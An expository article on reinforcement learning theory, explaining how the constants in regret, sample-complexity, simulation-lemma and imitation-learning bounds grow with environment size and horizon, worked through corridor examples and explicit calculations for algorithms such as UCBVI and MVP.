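# Safety guarantees whose constants grow with the size of the environment

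## What it means for a guarantee to hold up to a constant

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers in this field and in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them) prove many performance guarantees, which are theorems stating that, under certain conditions, the loss from using some method is at most a constant times a quantity that can be made small. The "constant" often varies with the problem. It may depend on how many situations the environment contains or on how far ahead the program has to plan, so a guarantee that is strong in a small environment can be too loose to rule anything out in a large one.

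Safety is a large part of why people want such theorems. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that without theory, developers have to evaluate reward learning (methods that infer from data what a system should be rewarded for) by experiment, which is expensive, and that the failures are hard to anticipate. A guarantee is available before deployment and covers situations nobody has tried, which make up almost all of a large environment. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a conversational agent's situation is the transcript so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts of twenty tokens. Nobody can test them all, and a bound proportional to their number is too large to be useful.

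### A robot in a corridor

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

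This example simplifies the navigation example in Agarwal and colleagues. A robot starts at the left end of a corridor of eleven cells, with a charging dock in the rightmost cell. It has two actions, forward and back, and moving back at the left wall leaves it where it is. The move that enters the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0. There are therefore S = 11 states and A = 2 actions.

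The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the second reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. The policy "always forward" collects its reward on the tenth move, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. When outcomes are random, the expected return is used instead. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. This bound is called the discount horizon and is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which here is 10. The alternative to discounting is to stop every run after a fixed number of steps, H, and count all rewards equally.

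### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the reward lost compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Suppose a policy moves forward or back with equal probability in the first cell and always forward after that. Its expected return is 0.352, so its regret is 0.035. In a corridor of 101 cells, the same policy has a regret of about 0.000003. This smaller regret does not reflect better performance, because the reward is now so distant that even the best policy has a return of only 0.00003.

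Normalised regret corrects for this by dividing the regret by the gap between the best and the worst achievable return, the convention that Skalse and colleagues adopt. A value of 1 means that the policy gets the worst achievable return. The worst policy in the corridor never reaches the dock and has a return of 0, so the wavering policy has a normalised regret of 1/11 in both the short corridor and the long one. Some theorists divide by the discount horizon instead, which is convenient for comparing sample sizes but can make a bad policy look good. By that measure, a robot that never leaves the first cell of the short corridor has a regret of under 4 per cent.

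A program that learns as it goes accumulates regret over time. If we drop the discounting and give the robot H = 20 steps per run, with a reward of 1 for arriving within them, the total number of steps over 10,000 runs is T = 200,000. One learner fails its first 100 runs and never fails again. Another arrives with probability 0.99 in every run. Both have an expected regret of 100.

The two learners differ in sample complexity, which is the amount of experience needed to reach a stated accuracy ε, usually with a stated probability. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration, uses it alongside regret and defines it as the number of times the learner's policy falls short of the best by more than ε. At ε = 0.005, the first learner has 100 bad runs and the second has 10,000. At ε = 0.05, the first still has 100 and the second has none. A bound on one measure is therefore not automatically a bound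 on the other, and for safety it can matter a good deal whether the loss comes all at once early on or in small amounts indefinitely.

### What big-O notation hides

Theorists usually shorten such bounds by writing that regret is O(g), read "of order g", where g is some formula. This means that regret is at most C times g for some constant C. A tilde over the O means that the formula also omits logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly.

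The notation leaves out at least three things, the least serious of which is a plain number. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026), which analyses learning from recorded data, includes a bound that applies in full only to state-action pairs that appear often enough in the data. Its summary table gives the threshold as "at least of order" the discount horizon times a logarithmic factor, but the theorem requires 17,408 times that product. At a discount horizon of 10, the threshold is 174,080 expected occurrences of a single pair, multiplied by the logarithmic factor.

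Such constants matter in practice. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Position*, tightened the constants in a well-known learning algorithm and cut its measured regret by a factor of 1.87 on average, without changing the order of the bound. But an absolute constant, however large, stays the same as the environment grows.

Big-O can also hide the condition that a guarantee holds only once the learner has had enough experience. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm whose regret is near the theoretical optimum "as T tends to infinity", but which existing theory guarantees only after S³AH⁶ steps. For the eleven-cell corridor with runs of twenty steps, that is about 170 billion steps.

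The most serious omission is the size of the environment. If T is the only variable in the formula, C can depend on S, A and γ. Reinforcement learning papers conventionally write these out so that only absolute constants stay hidden, and Chi and colleagues define their notation this way. But a quantity called a "constant" can still depend on S, A and γ. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) analyzes a classic method for adjusting a policy from the returns it earns. The full statement of its regret bound lists a constant with (1−γ)² in the numerator and 16S²A² in the denominator. Lengthening the corridor from 11 cells to 101 makes that factor about 84 times smaller.

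### A constant for each environment, or one for all of them

The order of the words in a theorem decides what kind of constant it has. "For every environment there is a constant" is a much weaker claim than "there is a constant that serves every environment". Two lines about corridors show the difference:

- For every corridor there is a number C such that the robot can reach the dock in C moves. (Take C = S − 1.)
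- There is no number C such that the robot can reach the dock in C moves in every corridor. (Whatever C is, take S = C + 2.)

Both lines are true. Each corridor has a constant, but these constants tend to infinity over the family of corridors. The stronger kind of constant, a single number that works for all environments, is called a uniform constant.

A branch of learning theory is built on this distinction. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that learn to classify examples, where the source of the data corresponds to the environment here. The classical theory requires one bound that holds for all sources, while universal learning requires only a bound of a given shape for each source, with constants that may depend on the source.

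The simplest case is a finite list of candidate classifiers, one of which makes no errors. The learner picks any candidate that fits all n training examples. Let ε be the smallest nonzero error rate on the list. Then the probability that some candidate with a nonzero error rate fits all n examples is at most the length of the list times (1−ε)ⁿ. For any fixed source, this bound falls exponentially with n, which is as fast as one could hope, but its size also depends on ε. With ten candidates and a hundred examples, the bound is below 0.0003 if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.001, the bound is about 9, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 1 per cent takes 66 examples in the first case and 6,905 in the second, so without knowing ε, one cannot use the bound to determine how many examples are enough.

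Bousquet and colleagues make a good case for the weaker kind of claim, on the grounds that in practice the source of the data is fixed and the worst case over all sources may never arise. An alignment theorist can use the same defence only if someone can compute the constant for the environment in which the system will run, or at least show that it is not enormous. Skalse and colleagues, for instance, say that many of their definitions and theorems are "implicitly parameterised" by the environment, so the constant in their regret bound may change from one environment to the next. Their theorem is still sound mathematics, but whether anyone can rely on it in a large environment depends on how the constant changes as the environment grows.

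### When a true bound is empty

A vacuous bound is true but no tighter than what holds trivially. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a paper on guarantees for language-model prompts, gives the example of a classifier whose error rate is proven only to be below some number greater than 100 per cent.

The trivial ceiling on regret is the total reward available. If each step gives a reward of at most 1, regret over T steps cannot exceed T, and Li and colleagues use this ceiling to work out how large T must be before a regret formula is informative. Often the true ceiling is lower than T. In 1,000 runs of the corridor, the robot can receive a reward of at most 1 per run, so its regret cannot exceed 1,000. A regret bound of 3,000 is therefore vacuous, even though it is far below the 20,000 steps the robot may take.

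Vacuous bounds are easier to spot when regret is normalised, because normalised regret can never exceed 1. If a guarantee bounds normalised regret by 50 times some measured error, it is vacuous unless the error is below 0.02. If that factor of 50 comes from a small environment and grows in proportion to S, the error must be below 0.00002 in an environment a thousand times larger. A bound below 1 can still be weak, since a bound of 0.9 permits the loss of nine tenths of everything at stake.

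### Upper bounds, lower bounds and four questions

The bounds so far are upper bounds, meaning that the loss is at most the stated amount. When an upper bound grows with the environment, the growth may be inherent to the problem or only a result of the proof. A lower bound can settle which by showing that no method, or no analysis of a given method, can do better than a stated amount in the worst case. If the upper and lower bounds agree except for an absolute constant, theorists regard the problem as closed.

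A variant of the corridor example illustrates both an upper and a lower bound. Suppose that the action that moves the robot forward differs from cell to cell, in a pattern the learner does not know. A learner that tries an action in each new cell and remembers the outcome makes at most one wrong move per cell, which gives an upper bound of S − 1 wrong moves across all its runs. Now suppose that a coin toss decides which action moves the robot forward in each cell. Any learner's first move in a new cell is then wrong half the time, so a learner that reaches the dock makes at least (S − 1)/2 wrong moves on average. Every learner must therefore make at least that many on some pattern, which gives a lower bound within a factor of two of the upper bound.

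Four questions bring out how much a guarantee with a constant in it is worth. The corridor has an answer to each.

1. What does the constant depend on? Here it depends on the number of cells. The number of runs does not matter, because the learner never has to repeat a mistake.
2. At what size does the bound become vacuous? A robot that makes twenty moves cannot make more than twenty wrong ones, so for a single run the bound is empty from 21 cells upwards. For a thousand runs it is empty from 20,001.
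3. Is there a matching lower bound? There is, so a cleverer algorithm could at best halve the number of mistakes, and it would still grow with the corridor.
4. Which assumption would remove the growth? If the same action moves the robot forward in every cell, one wrong move is enough to learn the whole corridor, whatever its length. The guarantee then no longer depends on S, but somebody has to know that the real corridor is built that way.

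## Learning an unknown environment state by state

Theorists call the setting of the last example tabular reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with one row for each state-action pair, and it can't use what it observes in one row to learn about the others. The guarantees for this setting are among the oldest in the field, and their constants grow with the size of the environment because the table has S × A rows, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

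### From exponential to polynomial

The first goal was to show that a learner does not need an exponential amount of experience. Suppose that the wrong action in any cell of the corridor sends the robot back to the start. A robot that moves at random then makes ten correct moves in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, and a hundred in a row about once in 10³⁰. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) note in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that such undirected exploration can take exponentially long, and that almost every algorithm with a polynomial guarantee directs its exploration towards what it has not yet tried.

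Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave the first such guarantee for general MDPs in 1998. It is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Their algorithm, E³ (for "explicit explore or exploit"), treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate where each one leads. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it plans using only the known part of the environment. Kearns and Singh proved that there must then be either a plan with a nearly optimal return within the known part or a plan with a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon. The experience required is polynomial in S, A, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ.

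R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, drops the explicit choice between the two plans. It plans as if every unfamiliar action led to the largest possible reward. Following that plan either earns a good return or takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it gathers the missing data. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, Sham Kakade bounded the number of steps such a learner spends on a policy more than ε worse than the best, which is the measure *EUBRL* uses. His upper bound grew with the square of the number of states, while his lower bound grew only linearly. Much of the later work has addressed the gap between them.

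### Why every row needs its own samples

The cleanest version of the question leaves exploration out. Give the learner a simulator, so that it can pick any state and action and see a random next state, as often as it likes. The obvious method draws N samples for every pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for that estimated environment. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this method comes within ε of the best return from every starting state once the total number of samples reaches the order of

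SA / ((1−γ)³ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. For an environment with 11 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.2 million samples. For a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (one per cent of the largest possible return), it gives 10 trillion.

The matching lower bound comes from a family of nearly identical environments. Each has S − 1 "live" states, which give a reward of 1 per step, and one "dead" state, which gives no reward and has no exit. Any action in a live state either leaves the learner where it is or moves it to the dead state. One action in each live state is slightly safer than the rest. In the baseline environment, this is always the first action. Each of the other environments differs from the baseline in a single live state, where a different action is the safer one, so there are 1 + (S − 1)(A − 1) environments.

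With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the safer action keeps the learner alive 96.7 per cent of the time, and the others 96.3 per cent. The expected return from a given state is 7.73 if the policy picks the safer action there and 7.50 if it picks another. That gap is larger than ε, so a wrong choice in even one state misses the target. Detecting the difference takes thousands of tries in each state, because the learner learns nothing about one state from tries in another. A learner that tests any row of the table too few times therefore fails in the environment where that row is the exception.

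This is why S and A appear as factors, and no better method can remove them while the states remain unrelated. Accepting a weaker policy does not help much either. Chen and colleagues note that even a policy better than a random guess requires about 1/(1−γ) samples per state-action pair, which comes to a billion samples in the larger example.

Theorists regard this problem as closed. The order of growth is settled, but the proofs leave the number of samples needed uncertain by a factor of several thousand. The lower bound has an explicit constant of 1/4096. For 11 states and two actions, it shows that 41 samples per state-action pair are too few for any method, while the upper bound is 100,000 times an unspecified constant and a logarithm.

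Chen and colleagues recount that a 2013 analysis of the same method achieved the optimal rate only with at least S²A/(1−γ)² samples, or about 10¹⁷ in the larger example. The extra factor of S came from the early proofs, which in effect required all S²A transition probabilities in the estimated environment to be accurate. Later proofs required only the average value of the next state to be accurate, which is a single number per row, and this reduced the requirement to the billion samples mentioned above.

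### How UCBVI explores

Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can try actions there, and any reward it loses along the way counts as regret. The standard algorithm is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar and colleagues introduced for episodes, or runs, of H steps. It repeats the same cycle in every episode.

1. For every state and action, the learner counts how often it has tried the pair and how often each next state followed. Dividing the second count by the first gives the estimated transition probabilities.
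2. It computes a bonus for each pair, which is large when the count is small. In the simpler version of the algorithm, with the constants that Drago and colleagues later derived, the bonus is 2HL/√N, where N is the count and L is a logarithmic factor.
3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first. The score of an action is its immediate reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus the bonus. The score may never rise from one episode to the next, and it starts at the largest reward still obtainable. The value of a state is the score of its best action.
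4. It plays the episode, taking the action with the highest score in each state, and adds what it saw to the counts.

The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, every score is at least as high as the true value. An episode's regret is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimated its own plan, and that amount comes from the bonuses along its path. Over n visits to a state-action pair, the bonuses add up in proportion to 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the T steps are spread evenly among them, and it is then of order √(SAT), so regret grows with the square root of both the number of steps and the table size.

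A second version of UCBVI replaces the H in the bonus with a measure of how much the value of the next state varies. The variances over an episode add up to at most the variance of the total return, so errors grow like √H instead of H. Azar and colleagues obtained regret of order √(HSAT) for it when T is at least H³S³A. The lower bound has the same order, and its proof uses the same kind of live and dead states as the simulator problem.

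A constant can matter a great deal even in the simple bonus. With three states, three actions, ten steps per episode, a million steps in total and δ = 0.1, L is about 22. The bonus then exceeds 10, the maximum total reward for an episode, until the learner has tried a state-action pair about 2,000 times. During this phase the pair's score stays at its ceiling, whatever the data. Azar and colleagues originally used 7 in the bonus where Drago and colleagues use 2, which makes the phase about twelve times as long.

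### Putting numbers into the bound

Most regret bounds do not come with explicit constants, which makes the theorem of Drago and colleagues unusually useful here. For the variance-based version of UCBVI with their tightened bonus, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T steps is at most

24eL√(HSAT) + 616eH²S²AL² + 4e√(H²TL), where L = ln(5HSAT/δ)

and e is about 2.718. The first term is the one with the optimal order. The second grows with T only through the logarithm, so it eventually becomes negligible, and theorists call it a lower-order term.

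Regret can never exceed T, so the theorem is vacuous until its three terms add up to less than T. With S = 3, A = 3, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, this happens at about 5.8 billion steps, or 580 million episodes, in an environment whose table has nine rows. At that point the second term accounts for 74 per cent of the bound, the first for 25 per cent and the third for under 1 per cent. The theorem guarantees regret of at most a tenth of T only after about 130 billion steps.

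The same calculation for a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps per episode gives about 10²⁴ steps, more than 99.9 per cent of which come from the second term. The table compares the full bound with versions that omit parts of it.

| Steps before the formula falls below T | S = 3, A = 3, H = 10 | S = 10⁶, A = 10, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| √(HSAT) alone, with a constant of 1 | 90 | 10⁹ |
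| Bound without its second term | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Full bound | 5.8 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

At a billion steps per second, the three figures for the large environment correspond to one second, about six months and 34 million years. Only the first row reflects something that no algorithm can avoid, and even there the true constant is unknown. Absolute constants and logarithms account for the increase from the first row to the second. The S² in the lower-order term accounts for the increase from the second to the third, which is a factor of 18 in the small environment and about 65 million in the large one.

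The appendix of Drago and colleagues lets us trace the constant 616. More than half of it, 336, comes from a safety margin in the bonus, which guarantees that the scores stay optimistic even though the algorithm has to estimate the variance. Another 200 comes from setting aside the early episodes and those that pass through rarely visited pairs, and counting their reward as zero. Most of the rest comes from solving an inequality that has the regret on both sides. All of these terms come from the proof method rather than from any environment shown to be hard.

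### Removing the extra factor of S

Proofs that the S² term is avoidable preceded the explicit constants, and the strongest of them removes the lower-order term altogether. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed a modified version of the MVP (monotonic value propagation) algorithm. They allowed the environment to behave differently at each step of an episode, which means there are SAH rows to learn instead of SA and raises the best possible regret over K episodes to the order of √(SAH³K). They proved that their modified version achieves this order from the first episode onwards, apart from logarithmic factors.

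Earlier algorithms reached the same order only after a long initial period called the burn-in, which MVP does not need. In this setting, UCBVI needs a burn-in of S³AH³ episodes, or 10²⁵ in the large environment of the table. UCBMQ, a 2021 algorithm, has a lower-order term without the square of S. This reduces the burn-in to SAH⁵ episodes, or 10¹⁷, though this number grows faster with the horizon.

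MVP's guarantee also covers the special case of an environment that behaves the same way at every step, but there it is a factor of √H above the lower bound. Chen and colleagues still describe the basic limits as settled in several major models but not in all.

The other qualification is the logarithmic factor. Zhang and colleagues' bound for MVP contains the square root of the fifth power of ln(SAHK/δ), multiplied by an unspecified constant. Suppose that constant is 1. In the environment with three states, MVP's bound stops being vacuous at 15 billion steps, when the logarithmic factor is about 4,100. UCBVI's bound does so sooner, at 5.8 billion steps. In the environment with a million states, MVP's bound becomes informative at about 10²⁰ steps, some ten thousand times sooner than UCBVI's. MVP's better order makes its bound informative sooner only in environments much larger than those in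 which anyone has compared the two algorithms.

### What the algorithms did when run

Drago and colleagues ran both algorithms in small environments. The first set had three states, three actions and episodes of five or ten steps, with random rewards and transition probabilities. They compared MVP with UCBVI using the simple bonus, the original variance-based bonus and their own tightened version of it. They ran 100,000 or a million episodes and averaged the results over ten environments. Both variance-based versions did far better than the simple version and MVP, whose regret began to level off only in the million-episode runs.

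The second test was RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer must keep swimming against the current to reach the best reward. With five states and ten steps per episode, the tightened version had about half the regret of the original. MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the runs ended at 100,000 episodes. The ranking was the same in a further set of random environments with up to ten states and ten actions, and the advantage of the tightened bonus grew with environment size.

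The main term of the tightened bonus is smaller than the original by a factor of √2. The number of visits needed to bring a bonus down to a given size grows with the square of its coefficient, so regret should fall by a factor of about 2, close to the measured average of 1.87. The leading term of the proven bound improved by a factor of only 5/4, so the size of the bonus predicted the drop in regret better than the bound did.

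The same reasoning partly explains MVP's result. In the version that Drago and colleagues tested, the variance term of the bonus has a coefficient of 460/9, or about 51, compared with 2 in the tightened UCBVI (the logarithms also differ somewhat). A bonus 25 times larger takes over 600 times as many visits to shrink to the same size. MVP also re-estimates only when its count for a pair has doubled, and then discards the older samples. Discarding data simplifies the proof and worsens the bound by only a constant factor, but the learner has to collect that experience again.

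None of these runs was nearly long enough for the theorem to give a meaningful bound. After a million episodes of ten steps, the explicit bound for the tightened UCBVI is about 2.8 billion, or 277 times the total reward available. The algorithm had still learned a good deal by then, partly because it caps the safety margin responsible for most of the 616. In this environment the cap applies until the learner has visited a state about a billion times at the same step of an episode, so the margin never reached the size that the proof allows for.

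### Do constants matter?

Drago and colleagues conclude that constants are critical, and that theorists are wrong to call a problem closed when the upper and lower bounds agree only in order. They are most concerned with the constants inside the algorithm, because an oversized bonus wastes real experience, and they treat a loose analysis as a lesser fault. They also suggest that designers prove lower bounds for their own algorithms, which would show how much of the regret in an upper bound can occur. Their appendix gives an example from the simpler bandit problem, which has only one state. A refined analysis of the UCB1 algorithm cut its confidence term by a constant factor, and regret fell noticeably.

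Drago and colleagues mention a further argument in their favour only in passing. Their "improved" leading constant is 24e, or about 65, which is larger than the 30 in the 2017 theorem because, they say, the original proof had lost a factor of e. They also found that the stated minimum number of steps for the simpler version was too small by a factor of H. These mistakes stood for eight years in one of the best-known results in the field, presumably because most readers ignored these numbers and had no reason to check them.

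The paper gives two counterarguments to its own position. The first is that an algorithm like MVP can be valuable for the techniques it introduces, whatever its constants. This seems right, since the proof for MVP was the first to show that a learner can achieve the optimal order of regret without burn-in. The second is that worst-case guarantees focus on pathological environments that rarely occur, so researchers would do better to improve measured performance directly. That is reasonable advice for a product that can be tested safely, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a guarantee because testing is not an option.

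Some alignment theorists who work with learning theory want a quantitative assessment of risk eventually, but would settle the qualitative questions first: whether any learner can succeed at all, whether its computing time is polynomial, and what its regret is up to logarithmic factors. Computer scientists similarly classify an algorithm by how its running time grows before measuring it on particular inputs. Part of the attraction is that only a few ideas are likely to matter at this level. A capable system may contain many tricks that make it somewhat more efficient, and theorists who had to account for each one might never get started.

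The two camps disagree less than it appears, because "constant" can refer to different things. A theorist studying what is possible in principle can leave the factor of 1.87 for later. The S² term is harder to set aside. It is polynomial and drops out of the order of the regret as T grows, so it meets both qualitative criteria, yet it delays the point at which the guarantee becomes informative from six months to 34 million years. Logarithms can also matter, as MVP's factor of 4,100 shows.

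The qualitative approach can also be made stricter by checking which quantity the bound is polynomial in. For the conversational agent described earlier, S is the number of possible transcripts, so a bound proportional to S is exponential in the length of the conversation. The same theorists acknowledge this limit. When a learner must be efficient relative to the length of the environment's description, they regard existing guarantees as confined to narrow cases such as small state spaces. By that standard, tabular learning is already infeasible for a twenty-token conversation, even with the bound in the first row of the table above, where the constant is 1 and there is no lower-order term.

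## Errors that accumulate over a long horizon

A long horizon, like a large number of states, can make a true bound vacuous. Even in an environment with two states, a small error at every step can add up over a long task until the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The two classic bounds, one for planning with an imperfect model and one for copying an expert, both grow with the square of the horizon. More recent bounds barely depend on the horizon. Some of the improvement comes from better proofs, but much of it depends on how each theorem scales rewards and what it holds fixed as the task gets longer.

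### Planning with a model that is slightly wrong

Suppose a learner has estimated every row of transition probabilities and uses the estimates to predict a policy's return. A row's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its estimated and true probabilities, and no row's error exceeds ε. Each row sums to 1, so its overestimates and underestimates are equal in total, and at most ε/2 of the probability is misplaced. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their work on exploration, bounds the error in the predicted return.

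1. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel, so the prediction error is γ times the difference between two averages, one using the true probabilities and values and the other using the estimated ones.
2. This difference has two parts. The first comes from changing the probabilities while keeping the true values, and the second from changing the values while keeping the estimated probabilities.
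3. True values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Both rows of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint from every value does not affect the first part. It leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)), so the first part is at most ε/(2(1−γ)).
4. The second part is an average of prediction errors, so it is at most D, the largest prediction error in any state.
5. Therefore D is at most γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²).

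Dividing the lemma's bound by the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), removes one factor of the discount horizon and leaves γε/(2(1−γ)). This reaches 1 at ε = 0.0202 for γ = 0.99 and at ε = 0.0020 for γ = 0.999. With a discount horizon of 100, the lemma is vacuous once about 1 per cent of the probability in each row is misplaced.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) found that the lemma's original proof overcounts errors. The proof allows another ε/2 of the probability to be misplaced at every step, so after more than 2/ε steps the misplaced probability would exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. The resulting bound is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)). If the original bound is x after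 normalisation, the new one is x/(1+x).

| Error per row (ε) | γ = 0.99, original | γ = 0.99, tight | γ = 0.999, original | γ = 0.999, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.497 | 9.99 | 0.909 |
| 0.2 | 9.90 | 0.908 | 99.9 | 0.990 |

The new bound never reaches 1. Lobel and Parr show that no better bound is possible, using an example with two states that each lead only to themselves. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives none, but the model wrongly assigns a probability of ε/2 to moving from the first to the second. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the true value of the first state is 100 and the predicted value is 50.25. The new bound equals this gap, while the original lemma allows an error of 99.

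The correction matters less when the model is accurate. With the corrected bound, ε must be at most about 0.0022 for γ = 0.99 and 0.00022 for γ = 0.999 to guarantee a normalised error of at most 10 per cent. With the original lemma, the limits are 0.0020 and 0.00020. A tenfold longer horizon still requires a model ten times as accurate, and the two-state example shows that no proof can remove this requirement.

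Learners usually use their models to choose actions as well as to make predictions. If a learner plans in its model and then follows the plan, it can lose up to twice the prediction error, because the model's value estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. For γ = 0.99, the doubled version of the tight bound becomes vacuous at ε = 0.0202, the same point at which the original prediction bound did.

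The lemma's bound also depends on S through ε, because estimating a row of S probabilities to a total error of ε takes on the order of S/ε² samples. A sample size calculated from the lemma is therefore about S/(1−γ) times the optimal tabular rate, or 100 million times for a million states and γ = 0.99. The excess comes from the analysis, as it did in the early tabular proofs.

The bound depends explicitly on S if the error is measured separately for each probability, as Kearns and Singh originally did. Lobel and Parr prove a tight bound of this kind for plans made up of multi-step skills, so the difference in value can actually grow with S. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, two sets of skills that differ by only 0.00001 in each entry can differ in value by half the maximum.

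### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's states and actions as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can compound once the policy acts alone, and proved a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

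Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of the expert's runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until it first deviates, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the probability that it deviates at some point in the episode is at most Hε. Deviating can add at most H to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most H²ε. The original papers write T instead of H, so the bound usually appears as T²ε. The total cost cannot exceed H, so the bound is vacuous once H reaches 1/ε. For example, a learner that agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time has no useful guarantee for an episode of 1,000 steps.

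One slip can do this much damage because it may take the learner to a state that no demonstration contains. The learner has no training data on what to do there, so its next action may be wrong too.

The bound cannot be improved if only ε is known. Suppose a 1,000-step route starts with a fork, and the wrong branch has a cost of 1 per step and no way back. A learner that always takes the wrong branch, but would copy the expert perfectly on the right one, disagrees with the expert in one state out of 1,000. Its ε is 0.001 and its total cost is 1,000, which equals H²ε.

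Errors spread evenly over the steps can also do serious damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example due to Kääriäinen in which a predictor outputs a yes-or-no sequence, and a wrong output makes the following outputs wrong until a second error reverses it. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, a predictor that always sees the correct previous output makes an average of one mistake in 1,000 steps. If it has to use its own previous output instead, the example's formula gives an average of 284 mistakes over the same number of steps.

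### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which collects the expert's advice in the states the learner itself reaches.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken.
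4. The learner adds the labels to its data, retrains on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best available policy in the states the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares policies that follow the learner for some number of steps and then hand over to the expert. Moving the handover by one step changes a single action. That action differs from the expert's with a probability that averages ε, and a differing action adds at most u to the cost.

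The horizon factor depends on whether the environment allows recovery. If the expert can recover from any slip with a loss of 5, then with H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001 the main term falls from 1,000 to 5. If a slip is irreversible, as at the fork, u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

The expert also has to keep answering over many rounds. With a limited number of runs per round, the theorem requires on the order of u²H² rounds, times a logarithm. In this example, that is 25 million rounds before multiplying by the logarithm and an unspecified constant. Ross and colleagues say that a finer analysis may reduce the growth from quadratic to nearly linear.

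### Counting whole demonstrations

The learner at the fork is strange because it gets the first step wrong even though every demonstration includes it. A training method that gave proper weight to each demonstration would have caught the mistake. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra used this observation in 2024 to show that behaviour cloning can avoid the extra horizon factors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the result relies on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the expert's action. Developers commonly use this loss to train on text.

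A simple case shows why the horizon disappears. Suppose that the expert's actions are not random and that the learner chooses from a finite list of equally predictable policies, one of which is the expert's. Log loss is infinite for a policy that disagrees with even one demonstrated action, so the learner picks a policy that fits all n demonstrations. Let p be the probability that the chosen policy departs from the expert at some point in an episode. The earlier counting argument for a list of classifiers then applies to whole episodes, and with probability at least 1 − δ it gives

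p ≤ ln(M/δ)/n,

where M is the length of the list. There is no H in the formula, because p refers to the whole episode.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, p is at most 0.00115. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the expected loss is also at most 0.00115, regardless of the episode's length. If the reward can be as high as 1 at each of H steps, the expected loss is at most 0.00115H, which is the same fraction of the maximum total reward. The older analysis would use 0.00115 as the average error per step and multiply it by H², giving 1,151 for an episode of 1,000 steps. It ignores that a longer demonstration gives more chances to detect a bad policy.

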